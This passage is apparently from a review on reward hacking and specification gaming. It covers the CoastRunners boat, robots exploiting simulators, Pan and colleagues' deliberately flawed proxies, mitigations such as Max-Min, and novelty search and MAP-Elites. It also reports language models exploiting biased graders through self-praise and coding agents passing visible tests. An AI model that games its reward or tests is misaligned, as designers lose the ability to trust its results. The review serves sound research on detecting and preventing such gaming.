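The best-known case of reward hacking comes from a boat-racing video game rather than a robot. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners using the game's score as its reward. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course but none directly for progress. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It scored on average 20% more than human players without finishing the race.

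Dharna and colleagues think that the same score would probably not have led the boat to circle forever if the course had had no lagoon, or a different arrangement of targets. They conclude that designers can't judge a reward function without considering the whole environment. The robot cases support this. In each one, the score matched the task only as long as something else held true, and a designer could remove the exploit in several places:

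| Case | What the score relied on | One possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| Stacking arm | The brick stays the right way up | Reward: check the brick's orientation |
| Six-legged robot | A walking robot stands on its feet | Stopping rule: end the trial if the robot turns over |
| Humanoid | Trials end when the torso drops | Stopping rule: restore the height cutoff |
| Hide-and-seek | Agents push only against the ground | Simulator: allow no force without ground contact |
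| Evolved circuit | The signal comes from the circuit | Sensor: measure for longer |
| CoastRunners | Hitting targets means moving along the course | Environment: stop the targets reappearing |

Only one of these repairs changes the reward formula. This makes it risky to copy a reward from another project, as many of the practitioners in Booth and colleagues' survey had done. The formula may have worked because of a cutoff, a starting position or a sensor that the new project lacks.

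The table also makes the assumptions look more obvious than they were. Lehman and colleagues warn that hindsight makes surprises seem predictable. Krakovna and colleagues argue that most such assumptions never occurred to the designer, and that more complex tasks are likely to involve more of them. A designer could perhaps list most of the assumptions for a robot that stacks two bricks, but nobody could be confident of having a complete list for one that tidies a bedroom.

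### Loopholes and inventions

Some unexpected behaviour is better than what the designer had in mind. Watson and Ficici evolved controllers for small two-wheeled robots that had to drive towards a light. They wanted to see whether evolution would find a well-known design that steers smoothly towards the light. Many of the robots instead reached it by spinning in loops. Spinning looked inefficient, but it still worked at high motor speeds, where the standard design could not correct its course fast enough. The spinning robots also coped better with differences in hardware and were less likely to get stuck in corners.

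In another experiment, Ecarlat and colleagues disabled a robot arm's gripper so that it could not open or close. They expected the arm to do little more than push a small box around a table. Instead, the arm learned to hit the box in a way that forced the gripper's fingers apart, so that they held the box firmly. Quanta Magazine similarly described box surfing as a use of tools that the programmers had not anticipated.

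Krakovna and colleagues place unexpected solutions on a spectrum, with the flipped brick at the undesirable end and Move 37 at the other. Move 37 was an unconventional move by the Go program AlphaGo that surprised experts in 2016 and helped the program win the game. The researchers see no objective way to distinguish between the two kinds of solution.

In most of these cases, the task metric seems to settle whether a behavior counts as success. A Go program succeeds if it wins, and a robot that turns a brick upside down instead of stacking it has failed. Cases are harder to judge when the designer has not yet decided what counts as success. For example, walking on its elbows is a useful skill for a robot with six broken feet, but a failure for one with a camera on its back.

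Another useful test is whether the behaviour would still work under different conditions. The robots' spinning worked on varied hardware. Box surfing would fail under real physics, and the evolved circuit would lose its signal if someone switched off the computers.

Banning all unexpected behavior would have ruled out the spinning robots, so a person has to look at what the robot does. Lehman and colleagues advise researchers to watch their simulated solutions regularly instead of relying on the scores. Human judges can still be fooled, as they were by a simulated gripper that hovered between the camera and the object.

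### What the collections leave out

A single well-documented case proves that an ordinary learning algorithm can find a loophole, which the theorems on hackable rewards do not establish. Recorded cases alone cannot show how often this happens, because a rate would require a count of all the rewards that researchers tried, including those that caused no trouble. Lehman and colleagues suspect from experience that misspecified fitness functions are the most common source of surprise in their field, and they propose a survey of how often researchers are surprised. Booth and colleagues came closer to a rate with a survey in which seven of 24 practitioners had seen an agent exploit a loophole, but they counted people rather than rewards.

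The collections also over-represent failures that are easy to see, because a case can be included only if somebody noticed the behaviour, worked out its cause and thought it worth reporting. An upside-down robot is obvious on video, but a policy that gains a little speed by wearing out the robot's gearbox early would look like a success. Publishing habits keep further cases out of view, as they did in Nelson and colleagues' survey.

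Some loopholes appear only after long training. The hiders learned to defend against ramps more than 200 million games before the seekers first surfed on boxes, so a team that stopped training in between would have had no reason to suspect the movement rule. Better-tuned training had similarly uncovered the Half-Cheetah's cartwheel.

Details also change as people retell these stories. Dharna and colleagues call CoastRunners an Atari game, but it was a web game that OpenAI ran through its own training software. Krakovna and colleagues describe the points for hitting targets as a shaping reward, although they were the game's score. These errors don't affect the main point of the story, but they matter to anyone who wants to know which kind of design mistake caused a failure.

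Few of the cases in this section involve physical robots. The stacking arm, the elbow-walking robot, the hip-sliding humanoid and the hide-and-seek agents all learned their exploits in simulation. The examples on real hardware are Bird and Layzell's circuit, Thompson's chip, and Watson and Ficici's wheeled robots. All three used evolution and predate the 2018 collection, so they are weak evidence about how often robots trained in 2025 or 2026 exploit their rewards on real hardware. The robot that pressed too hard on a patient's arm is more recent, but it was also simulated.

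## Experiments with deliberately flawed rewards

Experiments let researchers count the flawed rewards that cause no trouble, which the case collections omit. The researcher fixes a true reward, writes a proxy with a known flaw, trains a policy on the proxy alone and then scores the policy on both. Repeating this with different learners shows which differences between them make the damage worse. The method only works if a computer can calculate the true reward, which rules out tasks like tidying a room.

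### Nine flawed rewards

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) is the founding study. It defines nine proxy rewards for four simulations, in which a policy controls some of the cars on a road, sets social-distancing rules during a COVID outbreak, flies a plane in the Atari game Riverraid, or gives insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes.

Pan and colleagues sorted the flaws into three kinds. Suppose a robot should carry dishes to the kitchen quickly without breaking any. A *misweighted* proxy includes both speed and breakages but deducts too little for a broken plate. A proxy with an *ontological* error uses a different quantity to capture the same idea, such as the robot's driving speed instead of its delivery time. A proxy with a *scope* error covers too small an area, for instance by counting only plates that break in view of one camera.

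For each proxy, the researchers trained neural networks of many sizes, the largest with 100 to 10,000 times as many adjustable weights as the smallest. They then checked whether the true reward was lower for larger networks.

| Simulation | Flaw in the proxy | Kind of error | True reward fell | Sudden shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalizes acceleration too little | Misweighting | No | No |
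| Traffic | Penalizes lane changes too little | Misweighting | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Uses average speed instead of commute time | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Penalizes harm to health too little | Misweighting | No | No |
| COVID | Ignores political cost | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | Misweighting | No | No |
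| Riverraid | Penalizes shooting | Ontological | No | No |
| Diabetes | Uses health risk instead of treatment cost | Ontological | Yes | No |

The true reward fell in five cases. In four of them, it dropped sharply once the network reached a certain size, as the policy switched to a different strategy. A designer who tested only small networks would have had little warning of these drops.

Misweighting did harm in one of four cases and ontological errors in three of four, but these numbers are too small to rank the kinds of error. The two kinds also overlap, since ignoring political cost amounts to giving it a weight of zero. The total of five out of nine is not an estimate of how often designers' rewards fail in practice, because the researchers chose the flaws themselves.

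In the diabetes case, whether larger networks failed depends on the choice of true reward. They lowered the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin, which made treatment more expensive overall. Pan and colleagues counted this as a failure because they took the view of a patient who needs the cheapest treatment. Liu and colleagues later used the same simulation with patient cost as the proxy and a blood-glucose measure as the true reward. Many patients would probably prefer this second choice of true reward.

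### The car that stayed on the ramp

In the merging experiment, cars from an on-ramp must join a busy motorway. Most cars follow a standard model of human driving, and the learned policy controls the rest. It observes the positions and speeds of its own cars and their nearest neighbours, and sets how hard its cars accelerate or brake. The true reward favours short commutes and gentle acceleration, but the proxy reward replaces commute time with the average speed of all cars.

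Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the motorway traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp. This raised the average speed because the motorway cars, which kept moving, greatly outnumbered the stopped ones.

An example with invented numbers shows why the two measures disagree. Suppose 20 cars are on the motorway and one is on the ramp, and each has 1 km to travel. If the ramp car merges, it averages 20 m/s and the others slow from 30 to 27 m/s, so the average speed is 26.7 m/s and the average commute is 38 seconds. If it parks instead, the average speed is higher, at 28.6 m/s. But once it has waited for just over two minutes, the average commute is longer than if it had merged, and after ten minutes it is at least 60 seconds. The parked car can lower the average speed only so far, because its speed can't fall below zero, but its commute time keeps growing.

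The larger networks earned more proxy reward than the smaller ones because they had learned a better way to maximize the formula.

### Why correlation did not prevent the damage

Checking whether a proxy rises and falls with the true reward does not always reveal a bad proxy. Pan and colleagues calculated this correlation over 30 runs of a policy, once early in training and once when the policy's proxy score peaked. Reward hacking occurred even where the correlation was strongly positive, although the most highly correlated pairs of proxy and true rewards showed none.

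In the COVID simulation, for example, the proxy and the true reward have much in common because both include infections and restrictions. The larger policy learned to impose restrictions early, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. Pan and colleagues argue that this would be politically damaging, because the public would face restrictions before seeing signs of an outbreak. The proxy left out this damage, so it did not penalize the policy for causing it.

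The merging proxy was an exception, where Pan and colleagues found a negative correlation. But Laidlaw and colleagues, who define reward hacking using correlation under a reference policy, found a clear positive correlation for average speed in the same traffic simulator. They sampled a policy that drives much as people do and compared individual moments rather than whole runs. People rarely park on a ramp, so data on ordinary driving contains almost no information about what happens when a car does.

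### When better learners do more harm

Pan and colleagues also varied measures of capability other than network size. In Riverraid, longer training on the proxy that underweights smooth movement first raised both the proxy and true rewards, then lowered the true reward. The table lists that proxy as harmless because it records only the effect of network size, so the count of five depends on how one measures capability. In traffic, finer control over acceleration left the proxy score about the same but lowered the true reward. More COVID testing, which gave the policy better information, also tended to lower the true reward slightly.

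With some of the proxies, more capable learners did not lower the true reward. In Riverraid, the true reward is the game's score, while one proxy rewards the plane for staying alive and penalizes shooting. Larger networks steered better, survived longer and earned points by passing checkpoints, so both rewards rose. However, some agents found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level, where it could survive without shooting.

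*SpecBench* (2026) compared language-model coding agents on tests they could see and tests they could not. Nearly all the agents did well on the visible tests, but the stronger models' scores dropped less on the hidden ones, and their programs followed the written specification more closely. This doesn't contradict the traffic result, because a coding agent can read the specification, while the traffic policy learned only from its reward, as does a robot controller trained from scratch.

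A learner also has to come across a flaw before it can exploit it. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) planted biases in the model that graded a language model's answers. The language model learned to exploit biases towards certain wording and self-praise, but no hacking appeared in two other settings. The researchers suspect that the favoured behaviour was too rare there for the language model to discover in the time available.

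### The same failure from two causes

In a very small environment, a researcher can calculate the best possible policy and compare it with the learned one. *Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026) does this on a 5-by-5 teaching grid. The agent earns 10 for reaching the goal, eight steps away, and loses 0.1 for each step before that. Falling into a pit, four steps away, normally carries a penalty of 10 and ends the episode. Jueng changed that penalty into a reward and trained ten agents at each of two reward values.

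| Pit reward | Return for the nearest pit | Return for the goal | Best policy | Trained agents ending in a pit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.0 | 6.4 | Goal | 10 of 10 |
| 20 | 16.9 | 6.4 | Pit | 10 of 10 |

The agents behaved the same way with pit rewards of 20 and 5. With 20, they had learned the best policy for a bad reward. With 5, the goal was still worth more than a pit, but the agents kept falling into a pit before they could discover the goal. Jueng calls this an exploration failure and admits first mistaking it for reward hacking.

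With a discount factor of 0.95, the pit becomes the best choice when its reward passes 7.77. Without discounting, the threshold would be 9.6, so a pit reward of 9 makes the pit the best choice only because the agent discounts the later reward.

Jueng's distinction matters for choosing a repair, since better exploration would help at 5 but not at 20. The reward is still partly at fault at 5, as with the lamp behind the wall, because agents trained with the original penalty reached the goal and changing only the penalty stopped them.

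### A robot that hides the dirt

In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) deliberately built a loophole into a reward and then tested a fix. A simulated cleaning robot has 40 steps to deal with four patches of dirt on a 5-by-5 grid. It can vacuum up a patch and carry it to a bin, or cover the patch with a rug. The proxy reward counts the squares that look clean to a sensor, while the true reward counts deliveries to the bin.

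A robot trained on the proxy covered two patches and delivered none. It finished with a proxy score of 23 out of 24 and a true score of 0. Osei then deducted 2 points each time the robot covered dirt and 2 more if it ended the trial still carrying some. Covering a patch now earned 1 − 2 = −1, while picking one up and delivering it still earned 1. The retrained robot covered nothing and delivered two of the four patches, again with a proxy score of 23. (Osei's separate accounting lists a proxy gain of 2 for the first robot and 3 for the second, which doesn't fit equal final scores from the same starting layout.)

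The penalty does not account for all of the second robot's improvement. Osei also gave this robot 300 more training episodes and 20 demonstrations of cleaning without hiding dirt, which made up half the data in each training batch. In an earlier version, new data gradually overwrote the demonstrations and the robot's true score fell back towards the first robot's, so removing the incentive to hide dirt was evidently not enough to teach the robot to deliver it.

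Osei proved that in this world the proxy gain equals the number of deliveries plus the number of penalized acts. If a designer stopped the robot after K penalized acts, its deliveries could fall short of its proxy gain by at most K. The experiment used a penalty rather than a hard limit, so this guarantee did not apply to the trained robot. The proof also depends on having a complete list of ways to cheat, and there are only two in this world.

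### Training against every reward that fits

Other mitigations try not to rely on a list of known exploits. Pan and colleagues tested detectors that flag a policy when its actions differ too much from those of a trusted policy. Each detector did little better than chance on at least one task. In the merging experiment, the best detector gave a bad policy a higher alarm score than an acceptable one 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

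Several later methods have used the same simulations. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* tested its method with human preferences simulated from the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues penalized policies for differing from a reference policy in the states they visited and the actions they took. Liu and colleagues went further with Max-Min, which assumes that the true reward could be any function with a given correlation r to the proxy. At each stage of training, the method calculates the worst such reward for the current policy and adjusts the policy to do better under it. A second version considers only rewards that are weighted sums of known features, such as speed and acceleration.

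The table gives the gain in true reward over the reference policy, scaled by how much the reward varies under that policy. A negative number means the trained policy did worse than the reference.

| Task | Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty | Max-Min | Max-Min with known features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 16.9 | 12.7 | 16.5 |
| COVID | −1.0 | 1.3 | 3.7 |
| Diabetes | 6,000 | 6,300 | Not tested |
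| Watering tomatoes on a grid | 6.3 | 4.6 | Not tested |
| Language model | 8.3 | 5.4 | Not tested |

Max-Min had the better worst-case score on all five tasks. In traffic, its worst case was −268, compared with −19,600 for the older penalty. But Max-Min trains for worst-case performance, and many of the rewards it guards against are implausible. On the true reward, it did better on two tasks and worse on three. Max-Min could still be a good choice for a designer who fears a disaster more than a mediocre result.

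Max-Min is also sensitive to r, which designers rarely know. Liu and colleagues tried nine values of r in the traffic task, and only 0.3 and 0.4 produced a policy better than the reference. Seven of the nine corresponding settings of the older penalty did so, although those settings covered a narrower range. They chose 0.3 by its worst-case score, without using the true reward, so their selection method worked in this case. They say neither Max-Min nor the older penalty has a principled way to choose r when it is unknown.

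### Discounting rewards that the learner is unsure of

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, used disagreement as a warning sign. Five estimators predict the long-run value of each action, and three simulated human annotators rate its reward. The agent then ranks actions by

$$J = \frac{\mu}{1+\sigma_m+\sigma_h}$$

where μ is the average predicted value, σ_m is the disagreement among the estimators and σ_h the disagreement among the annotators. (This is the formula with Singha's chosen weights.) If an action has a predicted value of 8 and a total disagreement of 3, its score is 2. A more certain action with a value of 5 and a disagreement of 0.25 scores 4, so the agent prefers it.

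When values are negative, the formula raises the scores of uncertain actions instead of lowering them. If the same two actions were worth −8 and −5, their scores would be −2 and −4, and the agent would prefer the worse and less certain one. Singha proves that uncertainty lowers the score only when the predicted value is positive.

In a 10-by-10 grid, three trap squares paid a tempting 4 points each under the proxy, and the goal paid 10. Over the last 100 episodes, a standard learner visited the traps about 4,290 times and Singha's agent 274 times, a reduction of 93.6%. (Another of Singha's tables gives 141 and 10 visits for the same grid and period, a similar reduction from very different totals.)

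Even if Singha's agent avoided traps, it is unclear whether it learned the task, because its returns on a smaller grid are hard to reconcile. Its average true return was −4.0, exactly what an agent gets by taking 40 steps at −0.1 each without reaching the goal. But its reported proxy return was 9.1, which would fit an agent that reached the goal in about ten steps.

The simulated annotators also made the traps easy to detect. One rated them accurately, another found them mildly appealing, and the third scored them erratically, so they disagreed most where the agent needed a warning. Human judges can all make the same mistake, as when a gripper hovers between the camera and an object and seems to be grasping it. If the annotators agreed in this way, only the estimators' disagreement could lower the score.

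### Tests on robots

None of Pan and colleagues' four simulations involves a physical robot. The traffic simulation comes closest, but its policy only speeds cars up and slows them down. Liu and colleagues' tests add a grid world and a language model, and Osei's robot is a marker on a grid.

Singha tested two simulated robot bodies, a one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker. On the walker, standard methods reached returns of about 350, while Singha's method stayed near 110, the level of a reference policy trained to avoid jerky joint movements. Singha interprets the higher returns as exploitation of the simulator. But a robot that walks faster or stays upright for longer could also earn a higher return, so the higher returns are much weaker evidence of exploitation than a measured fall in true reward would be.

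*CriticHack* (2026) used the controlled design on a robot task that involves opening a drawer. The researchers trained the same starting policy five times with a learned visual reward called Robometer and five times with the simulator's record of task completion. Success rose with both rewards, but failures involving the wrong object were 9.2 percentage points more common with Robometer (p = 0.008). The study also evaluated policies on hardware.

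That starting policy came from supervised training, so it could serve as the reference policy that Max-Min needs. But Max-Min would also have to estimate how often a robot reaches each combination of joint positions, object positions and motor commands. Liu and colleagues found that their estimator could miss rare situations even in the much simpler diabetes simulation.

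## Experiments that reward new behaviour instead of progress

Pan and colleagues trained policies on flawed measures of success. Lehman and Stanley left measures of success out of the search and rewarded simulated robots only for behaving differently from earlier ones.

Lehman and Stanley's argument concerns *stepping stones*, the intermediate behaviours from which small changes lead to a solution. In an ambitious task, these often look nothing like the goal. A two-legged robot needs a steady rhythm to walk, but the first controllers that produce one still fall over. Scoring robots by distance favours whichever one falls furthest forward, so the search discards the controllers with a steady rhythm. If nobody can tell in advance which behaviours are stepping stones, they reason, the search should keep any genuinely different behaviour and build on it. Once the population has tried the various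 ways of falling over, a robot has to stay up longer to do something new.

### How novelty search works

*Novelty search* keeps the usual evolutionary loop and replaces the fitness function. The designer chooses a *behaviour descriptor*, a list of numbers that summarizes what a robot did in its trial. In a maze, this can be the two coordinates of the place where the robot stopped. The program runs each controller, records its descriptor and compares it with those of the current population and of an archive of earlier robots. The novelty of a behaviour x is its average distance from its k nearest neighbours:

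$$\rho(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathrm{dist}(x,\mu_i)$$

where μᵢ is the i-th nearest neighbour. The program breeds from the controllers with the highest novelty. It also adds any behaviour above a set novelty threshold to the archive, which discourages the search from going back over old ground. It checks whether a robot has reached the goal only to know when to stop.

For the lamp behind the wall, put the start at (0, 0), the lamp at (2, 0) and the open end of the wall at (1, 3.35), in metres. Suppose earlier robots stopped at the start and at two places against the wall, (1, 0) and (1, 0.2). With k = 2, three new robots score as follows:

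| Where the new robot stops | Straight-line distance to the lamp | Novelty |
|---|---|---|
| Against the wall, at (1, 0.1) | 1.0 m | 0.10 |
| At the open end of the wall | 3.5 m | 3.25 |
| At the lamp | 0 m | 1.01 |

The robot at the open end is farthest from the lamp but has the highest novelty, so it becomes a parent. After two robots have stopped there, a third scores almost nothing, and selection favours robots that go somewhere else. Reaching the lamp doesn't have to earn the highest novelty score, because the run ends when a robot gets there. Like the fitness function, the novelty score uses straight-line distances, so it contains no more information about the wall.

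Doncieux and Laflaquière (2020), in *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable*, show that novelty search, unlike picking parents at random, favours lineages that move around a lot in the space of behaviours. Controllers whose offspring behave in varied ways therefore tend to spread, which makes further discoveries more likely.

### Two mazes and a walking robot

Lehman and Stanley compared novelty search with a fitness function based on the robot's final distance from the goal. Both used the same evolutionary algorithm, which starts with small neural networks and gradually adds connections. They ran each method 40 times in two enclosed mazes, with up to 250,000 trials per run, and 100 times in a version of the hard maze with two outer walls removed. They also ran each method 50 times on a simulated two-legged robot that had 15 seconds to walk as far as it could.

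| Task | Novelty | Distance-based fitness | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze, runs solved | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard maze, runs solved | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard maze without two outer walls | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | Not reported |
| Walking, average distance | 4.04 m | 2.88 m | Not reported |

(A later passage in the paper gives four successes for fitness in the hard maze.)

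In the medium maze, novelty search needed about 18,000 trials on average, while fitness-based search needed about 56,000. In the hard maze, selecting for fitness was no better than selecting at random, because the robot first had to move much further from the goal.

The mazes were built with misleading dead ends, so the experiments show that novelty search can escape such traps but not how common they are. Lehman and Stanley did not test a fitness function based on the length of the remaining route, which a designer with a floor plan could have used. The robot's sensors also gave its controller the direction of the goal, although the novelty score included no information about the goal.

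Walking is a fairer test because nobody designed it to be deceptive. The descriptor was the position of the robot's centre of mass, recorded once a second. About 80% of the novelty runs produced a rhythmic gait, while over 40% of the fitness runs ended with a robot that took fewer than four steps. The best gait covered 13.7 m in the novelty runs and 6.8 m in the fitness runs. Distance had worked well as a score for six-legged robots, probably because they don't fall over so easily.

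Researchers usually help two-legged robots walk by forcing the gait to be symmetrical or rhythmic, but Lehman and Stanley left out these aids to keep the task hard. Their result therefore shows that novelty search can beat a score based only on distance, but not that it can beat a carefully tuned reward. They warn readers against concluding that novelty search is simply "better".

Other experiments support the maze result. Lehman and Stanley cite a replication by Mouret (2009) that used a different evolutionary algorithm. *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) reports tests in harder mazes, with 100 runs per method. In the hardest maze, fitness-based search never found the goal, while novelty search found it in 48 runs. Surprise search, which rewards robots for departing from the trend of recent generations, found it in 67 runs.

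### Too many ways to be new

Opening the hard maze to the space outside cut novelty search's success rate from 98% to 5%. In the closed maze, a robot could reach new places only by learning to get around walls. Once it could leave, it could score well for novelty by driving into the empty space outside in a slightly different direction from earlier robots.

Novelty search still solved the closed maze, with no significant loss of performance, when Lehman and Stanley used a long descriptor of 400 numbers that recorded the robot's position 200 times per trial. They suggest this worked because small networks produce simple behaviours first. The search also worked with a very coarse descriptor, which divided the maze into a 4-by-4 grid and treated all robots in the same square as identical, but it took about three times as long.

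The information missing from the descriptor mattered more. Novelty search solved the hard maze in only 11 of 40 runs when the fitness score itself was used as the descriptor. That descriptor gives the same score to two robots at the same distance from the goal, even if one is in a dead end and the other is on the right route.

Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, nevertheless say that novelty search does not work well in very large behaviour spaces. The two findings are compatible if the problem is the number of easy but useless ways to be new, rather than the length of the descriptor. For example, if a tidying robot handles ten objects that can each lie in any of 20 places, there are about 10 trillion arrangements. Nearly all are untidy, but novelty search would reward the robot for each one it had not produced before.

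*Novelty Search in Competitive Coevolution* (2014) found a similar problem in populations that evolve against each other. Searching for novelty in both populations explored the widest range of behaviour, but spent too much effort on behaviour with low fitness. The researchers did better by rewarding novelty only in controllers above a minimum fitness, which they raised during the run. This brings back the measure of progress that novelty search was meant to avoid, but only to exclude the worst controllers.

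The descriptor also reflects the designer's assumptions. *Agent Spaces* (2021), a theoretical paper, points out that the variety novelty search achieves and the final reward both depend on the practitioner's beliefs. In the maze, Lehman and Stanley described a robot by where it stopped because the task was to reach a place. If they had described it by its average speed, the search might have produced robots driving in circles at different speeds.

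### Keeping progress as one score among several

A designer can reward both novelty and fitness. One way is to add the two scores, but the designer must then choose a weight for each. Designers using *multi-objective* selection keep the scores separate and favour controllers on the *Pareto front*, the set of controllers that no other controller beats on one score without doing worse on the other.

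In the lamp example, the two scores could be closeness to the lamp and novelty. The robot at the wall is closer to the lamp, but the robot at the open end is more novel, so selection keeps both. If a third robot reaches the lamp, it beats the robot at the wall on both scores, and selection discards the robot at the wall.

In *Encouraging Behavioral Diversity in Evolutionary Robotics* (2012), Mouret and Doncieux compared several ways of encouraging varied behaviour, using three tasks and two controller encodings. Encouraging variety substantially improved evolution for every task and encoding, and multi-objective selection was the most efficient method.

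Their study also addresses the objection that somebody has to choose the descriptor. One of their measures converts each robot's sensor and motor readings into a string of zeros and ones, and counts the positions at which two strings differ. This requires no knowledge of the task, yet it worked at least as well as measures designed for each task. Doncieux and Mouret (2013) later found in *Behavioral Diversity with Multiple Behavioral Distances* that using several measures in one run improved performance and removed the need to pick the best one. Switching between measures worked better than averaging them and took less computation.

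The extra objective can also be specific to the task. Trianni and López-Ibáñez (2015), in *Advantages of Task-Specific Multi-Objective Optimisation in Evolutionary Robotics*, tested this in a maze, in a flocking swarm and in a task that robots could complete only by working together. A designer can add an objective that helps early in evolution, when no robot can yet do the task, and then use the original objective to choose a controller from the final Pareto front. The added objective therefore doesn't determine that choice, whereas a badly weighted bonus might.

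Lehman and Stanley note that multi-objective methods can still lead a search into a dead end, and that adding an objective sometimes makes a problem harder. Keeping two scores separate doesn't help if both rise as a robot approaches the same dead end.

### Keeping the best controller of each kind

*Quality-diversity* methods look for many different behaviours and try to make each one as good as possible. The best-known is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune describe in detail. The designer chooses a performance measure and a few dimensions of behaviour, then divides those dimensions into a grid of cells. The program works as follows:

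1. It tests some random controllers, and puts each one in the cell that matches its behaviour.
2. It picks a filled cell at random, copies the controller there and changes the copy slightly.
3. It tests the copy, measuring both its behaviour and its performance.
4. It puts the copy in the matching cell if that cell is empty or the copy outperforms the controller already there.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until it runs out of time or meets another stopping rule.

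Suppose the cells are one-metre squares of floor around the lamp, and performance is the energy left in the battery. A robot that stops at the open end of the wall fills the square there, and robots that stop elsewhere cannot displace it. Its offspring can then fill squares further along the route.

Mouret and Clune found that successful lineages often took such indirect paths. They evolved small neural networks to recognize patterns, running each method 20 times. MAP-Elites filled more cells, and with better networks, than ordinary evolution, random sampling or an earlier quality-diversity method. It even found a better single network than evolution that selected only for performance. Mouret and Clune describe these experiments as preliminary, and their ordinary evolutionary algorithm was a fairly weak baseline because it did nothing to encourage diversity.

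MAP-Elites can also replace a weight in the reward function with a dimension of its map. Cheney and colleagues wanted their soft robots to evolve to use more of a stiff, bone-like material. Rewarding its use might have produced robots with too much of it, and nobody knew the right amount. If the amount of this material is a dimension of the map, a designer can see the fastest robot found at each level and choose one afterwards.

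This takes far more computation when people care about many attributes. With five levels per dimension, a map of the eight driving attributes that Knox and colleagues list would have 390,625 cells, and a map of 20 would have about 95 trillion. The designer must also be able to measure every attribute. A map with no dimension for the force on a patient's arm would have kept the best-performing controller in each cell, regardless of how hard it pressed.

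### Recovering from a damaged leg

In *Robots that can adapt like animals*, Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014) used MAP-Elites to build the library of gaits that included elbow-walking, and tested the library on a physical six-legged robot. The map classified gaits by each foot's contact time, with five levels per foot, giving 15,625 cells. After 40 million simulated trials, which took about two weeks on one computer, roughly 13,000 cells contained a gait.

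A damaged robot can adapt without working out what has broken. It tries the gait with the highest predicted speed, measures its actual speed, and revises its predictions for similar gaits. Suppose the map predicts 0.30 m/s and the robot manages only 0.05. The prediction for another gait, which the statistical model gives a similarity of 0.6, changes by 0.6 × (0.05 − 0.30), from 0.28 to 0.13 m/s. An unrelated gait keeps its prediction of 0.25 m/s and becomes a better choice for the next trial. The robot also gives some preference to gaits whose speed is uncertain. It stops when a tested gait exceeds 90% of the best speed it still predicts.

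Cully and colleagues tested eight separately generated maps five times in each of six conditions. The table compares the median speed with that of a standard gait hand-designed for the intact robot.

| Condition | Hand-designed gait | Gait chosen from the map |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 m/s | 0.32 m/s |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 m/s | 0.24 m/s |
| One leg without power | 0.03 m/s | 0.22 m/s |
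| One leg missing | 0.04 m/s | 0.21 m/s |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 m/s | 0.17 m/s |
| Makeshift repair to one leg | 0.12 m/s | 0.30 m/s |

In the four damaged conditions, the robot typically needed eight trials and about a minute to find a new gait. The improvement over the hand-designed gait looks large because nobody designed that gait for a damaged robot. A stronger comparison comes from simulations by Cully and colleagues, in which the same kind of trial-and-error search, run without a map, failed to find a working controller.

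The choice of descriptor mattered little. In simulation, the robot recovered about as well when Cully and colleagues picked six descriptors at random from a list of 63. This is good evidence that walking robots don't need a perfect descriptor, although people had written the list. The robot still needed a correct task metric, since it chose its new gait by measuring its own walking speed. Walking speed is easy to measure, but a damaged robot tidying a bedroom would need some way to measure how well it was doing.

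### Learning or generating the descriptors

Other researchers have tried learning the behaviour space instead of designing it by hand. *Discovering and Exploiting Sparse Rewards in a Learned Behavior Space* (2021) does this because a hand-designed space requires prior knowledge of the system and the task. *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities* (2025) used a learned behaviour space on a physical four-legged robot, the Unitree A1. Its method, URSA, builds a collection of skills directly on the robot, which avoids relying on a simulator that may be wrong. URSA adapted to damage better than the methods it was compared with in five of nine simulated cases and three of five real ones, a modest advantage.

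Testing so many controllers is still demanding, even with learned descriptors. *Generation of Diverse and Functional Robot Designs using Superquadrics Parametrisation and Quality-Diversity* (2026) reports nearly 4,000 different robot bodies from a single run of a method based on MAP-Elites. The researchers note that MAP-Elites generally needs a lot of data and computing power. They produced this many designs with a controller that quickly shows whether a body can move.

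*Autonomously Acquiring Robot Manipulation Skills with Language-Driven Quality-Diversity* (Garrabé, Khoramshahi and Doncieux, 2026) uses a language model to write the descriptors, a success condition and three fitness functions from a plain description of the task. The program briefly tries all three fitness functions, keeps the one that produces the most successes, and fills a separate grid for each descriptor.

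Garrabé and colleagues tested their method on four simulated tasks: grasping a mug, turning on a hot tap, opening a drawer and sliding a mug across a table. In five attempts per task, each lasting 50 generations, it outperformed a version of MAP-Elites that used success conditions, fitness functions and descriptors written by experts. But the expert version had only one descriptor, while the language model's version had several, so the advantage may come from the number of descriptors rather than from who wrote them. Garrabé and colleagues also tested a simpler version in which the language model wrote only one descriptor. They expect the expert version to overtake it in producing useful variety if both run for longer.

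A varied collection of behaviours can help when a task description leaves out a requirement, because the robot's owner can add it after seeing what the robot does. Suppose a robot learns to grasp a mug, and its owner later asks it to use the handle. The robot can switch to a handle grasp without further training, but only if the search happened to find one.

The success condition still has to be right. Garrabé and colleagues call it critically important but relatively easy to write, which is true of their four tasks. A simulator can measure how far a drawer has opened, and their expert condition for grasping requires only that the mug touch the gripper and not the table. A gripper that lifted the mug at a steep angle would meet this condition, even though it could spill a full mug. Quality-diversity search may be especially likely to find such loopholes because it looks for as many different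 solutions as possible. It also displays the solutions side by side, so a designer who looks through them is more likely to notice the loopholes before using the robot.

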